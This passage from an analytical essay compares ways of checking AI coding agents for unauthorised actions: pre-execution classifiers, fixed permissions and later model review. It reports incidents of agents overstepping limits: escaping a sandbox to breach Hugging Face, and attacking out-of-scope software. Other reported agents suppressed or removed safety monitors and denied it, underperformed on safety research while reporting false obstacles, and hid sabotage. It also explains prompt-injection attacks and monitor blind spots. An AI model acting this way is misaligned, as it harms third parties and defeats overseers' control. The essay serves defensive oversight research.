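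The agent's reasoning could have helped or misled the classifier. If the agent had written, "The user didn't ask for a force-push, but the branch won't update without one," that would have been a clear warning, but "Cleaning up the PR includes rewriting its history" would have reinforced the classifier's mistake.

Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. The rules in the current documentation are stricter about both kinds of false consent. The user must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without naming the branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user makes clear that it is standing. Anthropic doesn't report how much these rules have reduced the miss rate.

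Models can accurately judge whether an operation is authorised when they are given the evidence. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote four situations for each of a set of operations, such as refunds and software deployments. The operation was identical in all four, but authorised in two and forbidden in two, for instance because someone had withdrawn an earlier permission. A monitor that always approved or always refused would therefore be wrong half the time. Of eight monitoring set-ups, two judged all 160 test cases correctly without seeing any agent's reasoning. The other six made mistakes, and one allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

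Each of those cases presented the policy, the request and the relevant permissions together. In a real session, the classifier has to find the evidence in a long conversation, and the user may never have stated the limits of a request. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, lists ambiguous intent among the conditions under which the classifier might allow a risky action.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on such tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, extent or risk of the work was not, and examined 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised ones, partly because 37% of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which are exempt from checking. When the usual command for a clean-up job was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying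 files instead, so the classifier never checked the change.

Even among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, and they stress that the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real work. The result does suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users express themselves.

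### Harm that the call does not show

A monitor that judges actions also needs information about what the action will do, and the text of a command often doesn't include it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove only temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

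Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. With auto mode on, 63% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so this tests auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own model. They then replaced the classifier with a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changes, and shows those changes to a model that decides whether to keep them. Harm fell to 7%, and the system blocked only 2% of the harmless versions.

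Reading the agent's reasoning would probably not have helped much here, because an agent that hasn't inspected the tool doesn't know about the hidden damage either. When the monitor saw only the command, 44% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 52% of the harmless twins. When it saw the whole dialogue, harm fell to 18%, but it blocked 62% of the twins. When Wu and colleagues showed it the command and its observed effects, without the dialogue, harm fell to 1% and it blocked none of the twins. These results favour judging actions if the monitor can see their consequences.

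### What hiding the reasoning gives up

The main objection to a monitor without access to the agent's reasoning is that it misses any admissions made there. One example is the agent that repairs the revenue report by reusing last month's billing figures. Auto mode would allow this edit without a check because the file is in the project. Even if the classifier examined the edit, or ran it and observed the effects, it would find a report that loads correctly. The only sign of trouble is the agent's remark in its reasoning that nobody will check.

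Anthropic accepts that its classifier can't catch such a case, but argues that blocking actions and monitoring reasoning complement each other. A block rule can still stop a model whose reasoning hides its bad intentions, and a separate monitor could find bad intentions in the reasoning of a model whose actions look harmless.

This answers the objection only if somebody runs both monitors. Anthropic's customers can't run the second monitor, because they don't receive the raw reasoning. Anthropic could run it for them, but if it did so only after the agent had acted, the false figures would already be in the report.

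If both monitors check a call before it runs, they will sometimes disagree. One way to keep Anthropic's protection against persuasion is to let the monitor that reads the reasoning add a block but never lift one. An admission in the reasoning would then stop a call that the classifier had approved, but a clever justification could not unblock one that the classifier had stopped.

Combining monitors in this way could block much more legitimate work. Jing and colleagues tested it on 1,215 access requests taken from public examples, allowing a request only if every monitor approved it. The best single monitor had wrongly approved one request. Adding a second monitor removed that mistake but also blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed. The second monitor was much less accurate and had the same evidence as the first. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning would at least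 have new information, so it might block less legitimate work for each mistake it prevented.

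## The case for fixed permissions before the action and model review after it

A monitor that judges pending calls can be wrong whether or not it reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of a small set of overeager actions. If an agent tried three wordings of the same call, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Claude Code limits retries, but a measured error rate still cannot guarantee that the classifier will block a particular action.

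People who take the third position want software permissions to settle as much as possible before the agent starts. A rule that lets the agent connect only to the sales database, for example, applies the same way every time, whatever explanation the agent gives. Soon after the actions have run, language models review the record, including the agent's reasoning. At that point they can spend minutes on a case and look at a whole sequence of calls. A false alarm takes up some of an investigator's time but does not stop the agent's work, and persuasive reasoning can mislead the reviewer but cannot give the agent more access.

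OpenAI comes close to this arrangement when it trains its strongest models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes with no live internet access, where monitors track what the models do.

### A firewall for tool calls

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, present an open-source program that enforces fixed rules on tool calls. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. One piece of feedback contains a planted instruction, and the agent responds with a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. A logging tool would record this only after the agent had attempted it. Aegis intervenes earlier:

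1. When the model's output contains a tool call, Aegis suspends the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server.
2. The server extracts all the text in the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, where an attacker might try to bury a command. If there is too much to extract, it treats the call as suspicious.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as tampered database queries, paths to password files and personal data. The contents count for more than the tool's name, so a harmless label doesn't protect a dangerous call.
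4. It checks the call against the operator's policies, which specify what fields and values a call may contain.
5. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person. While a call is on hold, for up to five minutes, the agent can do nothing else.

A language model can help the operator write the policies, but no model takes part in the decision, so the check is fast. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically needs 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

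Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test by Yuan and colleagues and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. The researchers assembled the attacks from documented techniques, the same techniques that Aegis's patterns target, and they acknowledge that new variants might get through. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 7%.

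All six false positives were legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common attack. The agent repairing the revenue report could easily write such a query, for example to select orders from either of two regions. An operator can exempt a particular tool without switching the pattern off everywhere.

The test has a more basic limit as evidence about permission, because it used recognisable attacks, whereas an overeager agent usually issues an ordinary command. The agent in Anthropic's log that deleted branches of a shared repository didn't need to disguise anything. To stop it, the operator would have had to write a policy on which branches it could delete. Yuan and colleagues also suggest a future version that checks whether the agent's reasoning is consistent with its tool call, so even a rule-based firewall might end up reading the reasoning.

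### Withdrawing a tool after untrusted input

A rule can also take account of what the agent has already read. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a mathematical model of a capability monitor, which keeps a set *C* of the tools that the agent may use at the moment. It works as follows:

- The monitor allows a request to use a tool *t* only if *t* is in *C*.
- A trusted input, such as an approval from the user, can add tools to *C*.
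- When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor removes a fixed set of tools *R*, so that *C* becomes *C* \ *R*.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email, and the agent also has her account number in memory. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web page whose address includes that number. If the agent follows it, whoever runs the page receives the number. But if *R* includes the tool for fetching web pages, the agent loses that tool when it reads the email, and the monitor denies the call whether or not it recognises the email as an attack.

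Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. An agent is "relatively secure" if it has no leak that the reference agent doesn't also have. Dongol proves that an agent following any plan is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof, verified by the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL, assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Tests on known attacks can't establish anything this general, and Dongol cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted to their targets got past twelve recent defences.

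The monitor has to withdraw the tools early enough. If the agent reads the email and then a secret before it loses the ability to send messages, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret. Withdrawing the tool after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret is still too late to protect anything already in the agent's memory.

This protection can also stop the agent from doing its job. An agent can't answer an email if it loses the sending tool when it reads the email. The proof doesn't account for this, because the reference agent loses the tool as well. Even a monitor that denied every call would count as secure.

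Alice could restore the tool by approving a reply, but her protection depends on what the approval covers. If it covers the next message regardless of content, a planted instruction can use it to send out her private data, and the monitor then denies the reply she wanted. If it covers only the exact contents of her reply, the planted call succeeds only when it sends that same reply. The fingerprinted confirmations in *The Claws in Plain Sight* give the same protection.

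The theorem requires a trusted component to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it does not cover Codex or Claude Code, where the model chooses each call during the task. The theorem also concerns leaks rather than whether the agent had permission to act. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, but an email that is not a meeting request gets the agent to send the calendar anyway. This action is unauthorised but still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine request.

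### The found password under a fixed rule

In the database-password case, the agent makes the same call whatever it writes first, so a fixed rule treats all three versions alike. If the operator allows database connections only with the report's own login, the software denies the call each time, even when the agent argues that the request covers the password. It also denies the call when the agent says nothing about permission, the version in which reading the reasoning helped least.

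But the rule has to apply at the right level. A capability monitor that treated "query a database" as a single tool would allow the call, because the agent has that tool and the monitor doesn't check the arguments. An Aegis policy could check the arguments and require the sales database's address, but if the agent wrote a script to open the connection and then ran it, the arguments might contain only the script's name. A network rule that keeps the agent's machine away from the billing database would stop both the direct query and the script, as would keeping the billing team's password out of the shared folder. Withdrawing tools after untrusted input would not help here, because the agent never read anything from an outsider.

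Other questions of consent are much harder to write as rules. Software can allow or forbid edits to the report's source code, but it can't tell a genuine repair from an edit that reuses last month's billing figures. A rule written in advance also can't determine which branches a user meant by "clean up my branches".

A fixed rule also can't recognise permission that nobody has recorded in a form the software can check. If the billing team tells someone in sales that the agent may use the billing database this once, the software will refuse until an administrator changes the rule. The administrator might then grant standing access to save trouble next time, which would let the agent query billing data for tasks the billing team never agreed to.

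### Reviewing the record afterwards

Reviewers have to find the unauthorised actions that the fixed permissions let through. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models, to review nearly all of its staff's use of coding agents. The monitor received all of the agent's input, reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI aimed to have people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

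The news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. No real session triggered the highest alert level. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but that is an easy test, since employees report only what they notice. OpenAI said that a faster version might eventually check actions before they ran.

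OpenAI's auto-review now does check some calls in advance, but without the agent's hidden reasoning. The monitors that read the reasoning still work after the fact. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes four layers of review. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and the technology news site Diario TI, they work like this:

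- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, in case they miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Frontier training runs and the staff's use of Codex skip this layer.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For frontier training and staff use of Codex, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.
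- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the whole history, look up what an evaluation was for, and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study.
- Layer 3 covers sensitive work. It compares the agent's record with outside evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person.

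The most serious alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. But false alarms limit how often OpenAI can page people. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Most others can do so only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for staff use of Codex, the activity most like repairing a revenue report. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert about it within 30 minutes.

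All this takes a lot of extra computing, about 20% more during development according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

OpenAI also runs a version of the system on some customers' use of its most capable models, so they benefit from monitoring of reasoning they can't read. This version can pause a conversation and notify the customer, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff.

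Reviewing actions afterwards also has an advantage during training. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intent as the agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment did. It would be harder to keep a blocking monitor from influencing training, because an agent whose reasoning got a forbidden call past the monitor would be more likely to finish the task and earn the reward.

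METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring and found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them and is still working on one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows how both fixed limits and later review can fail. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. They then found login tokens left exposed online and used them to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they expected to find solutions to their test. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code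 on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The rule against internet access was fixed and clear, but the agents found a flaw in a service the rule depended on. A formal proof would not have prevented this, because Dongol's theorem assumes that every call goes through the monitor. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Model review needs protection too. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports two later cases in which agents weakened the company's monitoring while changing its software.

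OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the original evaluation. Ordinary security tools raised an alarm on June 27, about two weeks before the breach. Responders traced the suspicious activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had already gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. After the service failed on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. By the next day the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

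OpenAI later ran its strengthened monitors on a replay of the agents' recorded behaviour. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes such an alert would have given staff time to intervene before the agents reached any outside service.

The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI carried it out itself, on the incident that had led it to strengthen the monitors. It also can't show that staff would have acted on the alert, and in June they had let the run continue. An alert "more than 30 hours" before the breach could also have come too late for another victim, a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. OpenAI's timeline shows agents running code in that customer's workload about 44 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

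A case from September is better evidence, because the monitors were running at the time. During a training run, a model in a supposedly isolated environment reached the internet through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it improved its containment.

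The company also tried its auto-review on records of the Hugging Face incident. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is a reason to include a model in the decision before an action runs, since auto-review could have stopped those actions, while the later monitors could only have reported them.

### Actions that do their harm at once

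The Hugging Face break-in unfolded over several days, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes, so a half-hour delay would have mattered little. But if an agent sends a secret key to a stranger or deletes the only copy of a file, an alert 15 minutes later can only help people deal with the consequences. Even in the September case, the model had already reached the internet when the monitors flagged it.

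In the password case, by the time of a later review, the agent would already have logged in, run the query and put the billing figures in the report. The billing team could change its password, but people in sales might have seen the figures. Later review would work better for the edit that reuses last month's numbers. If the report was still unopened when a reviewer found the agent's remark that nobody will check, someone could undo the edit.

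One remedy is to use fixed rules that delay harmful actions or make them easier to reverse. For example, the software could keep deleted files for a day or hold outgoing payments for an hour. A reviewer who received an alert after 15 minutes could then restore the file or cancel the payment. Wu and colleagues do something similar for commands that change files, by trying them first in an isolated workspace. But the operator has to know in advance which actions need these rules, and some work is too urgent to delay.

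Fixed permissions and later review can't stop an action that the task requires the software to allow, that does its harm at once, and that looks harmless in the tool call. For example, an agent allowed to email the revenue report to managers might attach figures just after noting in its reasoning that some of the managers aren't allowed to see them. A fixed rule would let the email through, and later review would find the remark too late. Only a monitor that read the reasoning before the email was sent could use the remark to block it, and only if the agent had written the remark down.

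## What agents' reasoning says about permission before they overstep

The three positions differ first on whether agents write such remarks down before they overstep. In the evidence from 2026, some agents recognised a limit and went past it, others argued that they had permission when they didn't, and many wrote almost nothing about the action that broke the rules. Much of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises in which evaluators could read the raw reasoning.

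### Recognising a limit and going past it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation modelled on recent incidents in which agents attacked real open-source software projects during tests. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target relies on.

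Each of the 100 scenarios gave the agent a hacking exercise with a named target and a list of networks that were in scope. The public internet was not on the list, but the agent appeared to have access to it. Most scenarios began with a summary of the agent's earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Other language models simulated the results of the agent's tool calls, so its actions could not reach real systems. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project.

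Published figures for Astra range from 12% to 32% of runs, mainly because AISI kept revising the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the 12% figure, which comes from an early version of the test. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and obtained 29.2%, or 146 attacks if all 500 runs counted, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*. The 32% figure comes from a larger comparison by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

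| Source | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early version | 12% (60 of 499 runs) | – | – |
| Souly and colleagues, September | 29.2% | 6.3% | 0%, on fewer scenarios |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, November | 32% | 7% | 0% |

When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so its zero does not mean that it respected the limits. Astra and Sol, by contrast, mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

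Souly and colleagues tested Astra further on the 10 scenarios in which it had overstepped most often in early testing. It attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When they added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it attacked in only 4 of 49. OpenAI's system card reports a similar drop for the early version, from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500, once the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Most of the attacks therefore depended on instructions that left some room for interpretation.

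Astra's reasoning contained plenty of evidence that a monitor could use. In the early version, Astra considered the scope of the exercise in every run within a subset likely to produce attacks. It sometimes classified a target as out of scope but attacked anyway, reasoning that the attack was designed to be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that no other route was left.

Astra also asked for permission to take specific actions in 82% of runs on the 10 selected scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The harness automatically answered every question with a stock instruction to proceed "using your best judgement". In 44% of runs Astra treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. Both percentages come from scenarios chosen because Astra misbehaved in them, so they would probably be lower across all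 100 scenarios.

A monitor reading that reasoning could detect that the agent had recognised it needed approval and suspected that no person had given it. A monitor that can't read the reasoning, such as Anthropic's classifier, would see only the stock reply, placed among the user's messages, and might mistake it for consent, as the classifier did with "clean up the PR". Anthropic's newer rule that the user must describe the exact action should prevent this.

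But even an explicit statement helps only if the monitor detects it. Astra writes in a clipped style unlike that of earlier models, and AISI's tools sometimes missed its remarks that the environment was simulated when analysing whole transcripts. The researchers got better results by assessing each message and block of reasoning separately.

Those remarks also make the attack rates harder to interpret. In the November tests, Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Souly and colleagues reply that it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that going outside the scope broke its instructions in any case. The second reply is enough for a permission monitor, because a target that isn't on the list is off limits whether or not it is real.

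Forkast reports that in its chain of thought, GPT-5.6 Sol often described its strategies as cheating, but it played them down or left them out in its summaries to users. In 76% of the cases in which it actively continued sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it.

### Arguing permission into existence

In October 2026, two of OpenAI's agents decided during ordinary engineering work that they could weaken the company's monitoring. In the first case, on October 3, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack and told it not to post anything there. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent initially decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its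 mind, had the alerts suppressed, and told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

Three days later, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy some code without changing the user's tools. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the safety monitor. When Astra delegated the job to a subagent, it softened that requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the code it was copying. Both Astra and the subagent took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. When the user later asked, Astra denied removing it.

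The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both agents considered keeping the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". By the time each agent acted, its reasoning matched its action, so the error could be found only by checking the instructions. A ban on posting in Slack doesn't clearly cover safety alerts, and an agent can't gain authority by rewording an order it passes on.

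The earlier reasoning would also have helped a monitor. The Sol agent had written down the more sensible reading of its instructions before abandoning it, and its subagent had objected. A monitor could escalate such a reversal, but the reversal wouldn't justify an automatic block, because agents also revise a first reading when they find it was too cautious.

OpenAI's monitoring gave neither case its highest severity rating, and nothing stopped either run automatically. The company has since instructed auto-review to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Auto-review doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning, so it has to recognise the forbidden action rather than the faulty argument behind it. This should work well for this action, but it won't help if an agent decides it may remove a different safeguard.

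During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It described that person as a simulated character, which, if true, would have made the attack a permitted part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much this belief mattered. Starting from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, they edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was real and uninvolved or that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the agent continue, with simulated tool results, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run they observed.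 When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers separately asked several models whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 gave more plainly invalid reasons than any other model they tested. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, although a person using a coding assistant would have one too. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the agent seems to conclude what it needs to believe to finish the task.

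A monitor that accepts such reasoning can miss an unauthorised action. Anthropic concluded that, in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, its own after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the agent's reasoning would have justified it. Howe and Carroll had shown this effect only with small models. Anthropic's conclusion is an estimate about one incident, but it suggests that the problem extends to much stronger models. A monitor that checked whether the target was on the list of permitted systems would be harder to mislead than one that assessed whether the agent's explanation was plausible.

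An agent's argument can also lie only in its choice of words. In OpenAI's tests with impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI considers Astra's wording consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment. The wording differs markedly from that in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), where models planning to cheat on a task commonly wrote things like "Let's hack".

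### Writing little or nothing

AISI found much less reasoning about permission in a July 2026 study of its own cybersecurity tests, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The study defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. Examples include searching the internet for solutions and attacking the system that runs the test. AISI used a language model to label cheating attempts in each agent's full record of reasoning and actions, and found that every model cheated in some runs.

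The agents often wrote nothing about the cheating action in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets its own amount of reasoning at each step, rarely produced any for that action. Other agents considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The labelling model could read the reasoning, so it probably spotted cheating more easily when the reasoning mentioned it. If so, the study underestimates the share of cheating that agents don't mention.

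When questioned afterwards, the agents didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have genuinely misunderstood the rules, in which case they would have had no reason to write in their chain of thought that they were breaking them.

Järviniemi and colleagues counted something similar in their replays of the July incident. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which an agent attacked a stranger's software contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Reasoning about harm is not the same as reasoning about permission, but if an agent wrote about neither, a monitor would have no written evidence to quote against it.

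Astra has also withheld effort without disclosing it. OpenAI researchers noticed that on safety research it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi, a follow-up experiment presented otherwise matched coding tasks either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. Sol showed essentially no gap.

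In most of the sessions that first raised concern, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. In the experiment, most of the gap remained after the researchers excluded every run with an open refusal or a stated decision to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when they also excluded every run whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

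A flag for ethical doubt would be hard to act on. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning expressed such doubt in 7.9% of safety-related tasks, but in only 0.25% did it include an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. A monitor that flagged every doubt would therefore raise about 32 flags for each explicit decision. Some of the other flagged tasks might involve underperformance that Astra's reasoning never mentioned, but many could be harmless hesitation. OpenAI's Marcus Williams suggests that Astra finds these tasks dubious and doesn't want to refuse them openly, and the company has no evidence that the underperformance is strategic.

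Even with a clear sign that an agent is leaving work undone, a pre-execution check could do little about it. The check can hold a call that goes too far, but an agent may leave work undone without making any forbidden call.

### Whether the reasoning reflects the choice

When an agent's reasoning doesn't mention permission, the agent may never have considered it, or the need for permission may have influenced the agent without appearing in the text. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the agent's choice.

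Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models' reasoning mentions the information they use. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. One type of hint came with a statement that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. Claude's reasoning mentioned this type 41% of the time and R1's 19%, so when either model used the information, its reasoning usually left out where it came from.

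Zaman and Srivastava have since argued that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. No written account can include everything that influenced a model. A hint can also affect the answer through the written reasoning without appearing in it, by steering the model towards an argument that it then writes out and follows.

For a monitor deciding whether to block a call, an account that doesn't mention that the agent lacks permission is no more useful than a false one. The difference matters more for finding a remedy, since longer reasoning might include what was left out. OpenAI's system card offers some support for this. Astra's reasoning tends to be short and often leaves out what a monitor needs, but in several tests it was about as informative as Sol's when the two wrote similar amounts.

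In other tests, extra length did not help. When OpenAI changed a task in a way that shifted Astra's answers, the reasoning sometimes gave a seemingly independent rationale, which made the influence of the change hard to detect. On one set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged that influence more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning revealed less.

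The Mythos 5 replays point to a similar problem. If the agent attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, evidence against that belief should have made the attack less common. The edits changed what the agent answered when asked, but not how often it attacked. This is indirect evidence, because the answers came from separate questioning and the agent may not have drawn the same conclusion while working. Still, it suggests that refuting an agent's stated reason won't necessarily change its behaviour, so a monitor that finds the reason false should block the call and not merely correct the agent.

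Faithfulness matters less when the agent admits that it lacks permission. If the agent writes "Nobody gave it to me for this job", that is a good reason to check the record and block the call, whether or not the thought affected the agent's decision.

### Which disagreement each pattern would trigger

A monitor that compared the reasoning, the pending call and the record would find the following in these cases:

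| What the agent wrote | Examples | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| It recognised a limit | Astra classified a target as out of scope and attacked it | The agent writes that it lacks permission and makes the call anyway |
| It argued that it had permission | Astra relied on an automated reply; two agents reinterpreted their instructions and weakened monitoring; Mythos 5 treated a real person as part of the exercise | The claimed permission is not in the record |
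| It wrote little or nothing | Many of the cheating attempts in AISI's tests; most of Astra's underperformance on safety research | None |

A single run can move from one row to another. Astra's request for approval showed that it recognised that it needed approval. It then accepted the stock reply and claimed an approval that was not in the record. A monitor that had access to the earlier request would have stronger grounds to block the action than one that read only the last few lines.

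None of these cases clearly shows the remaining kind of disagreement, in which an agent describes one action in its reasoning and attempts another. The agents misled users and outside developers, but when their reasoning mentioned the action, it generally matched what they did. This kind of disagreement may be more common when someone tells a model to evade its monitor.

When the agent argued that it had permission, the monitor's success would depend on how complete its record of the agent's instructions was. In Astra's October case, the order never to disable the monitor came from another agent, so a record limited to the user's messages would have missed it. AISI's cheating study shows that a monitor can still catch an action that breaks a stated rule when the agent writes nothing about permission.

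Hacking exercises encourage agents to look for ways around obstacles, so they may overstate how often agents overstep in office work. OpenAI had its models redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff, again with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour. One flagged attempt closely resembles the case of the found password. After a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret access token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted this.

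## Whether reading the reasoning makes a monitor more accurate

A monitor can draw the wrong conclusion even when an agent's reasoning is revealing. Researchers test this by comparing a monitor's errors when it is given the agent's actions, the agent's reasoning, or both. In a March 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, adding the reasoning raised a monitor's recall from 60% to 95%. But in a 2026 test with a far stronger monitor, adding the reasoning more than doubled the share of violations it missed.

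### OpenAI's evaluation suite

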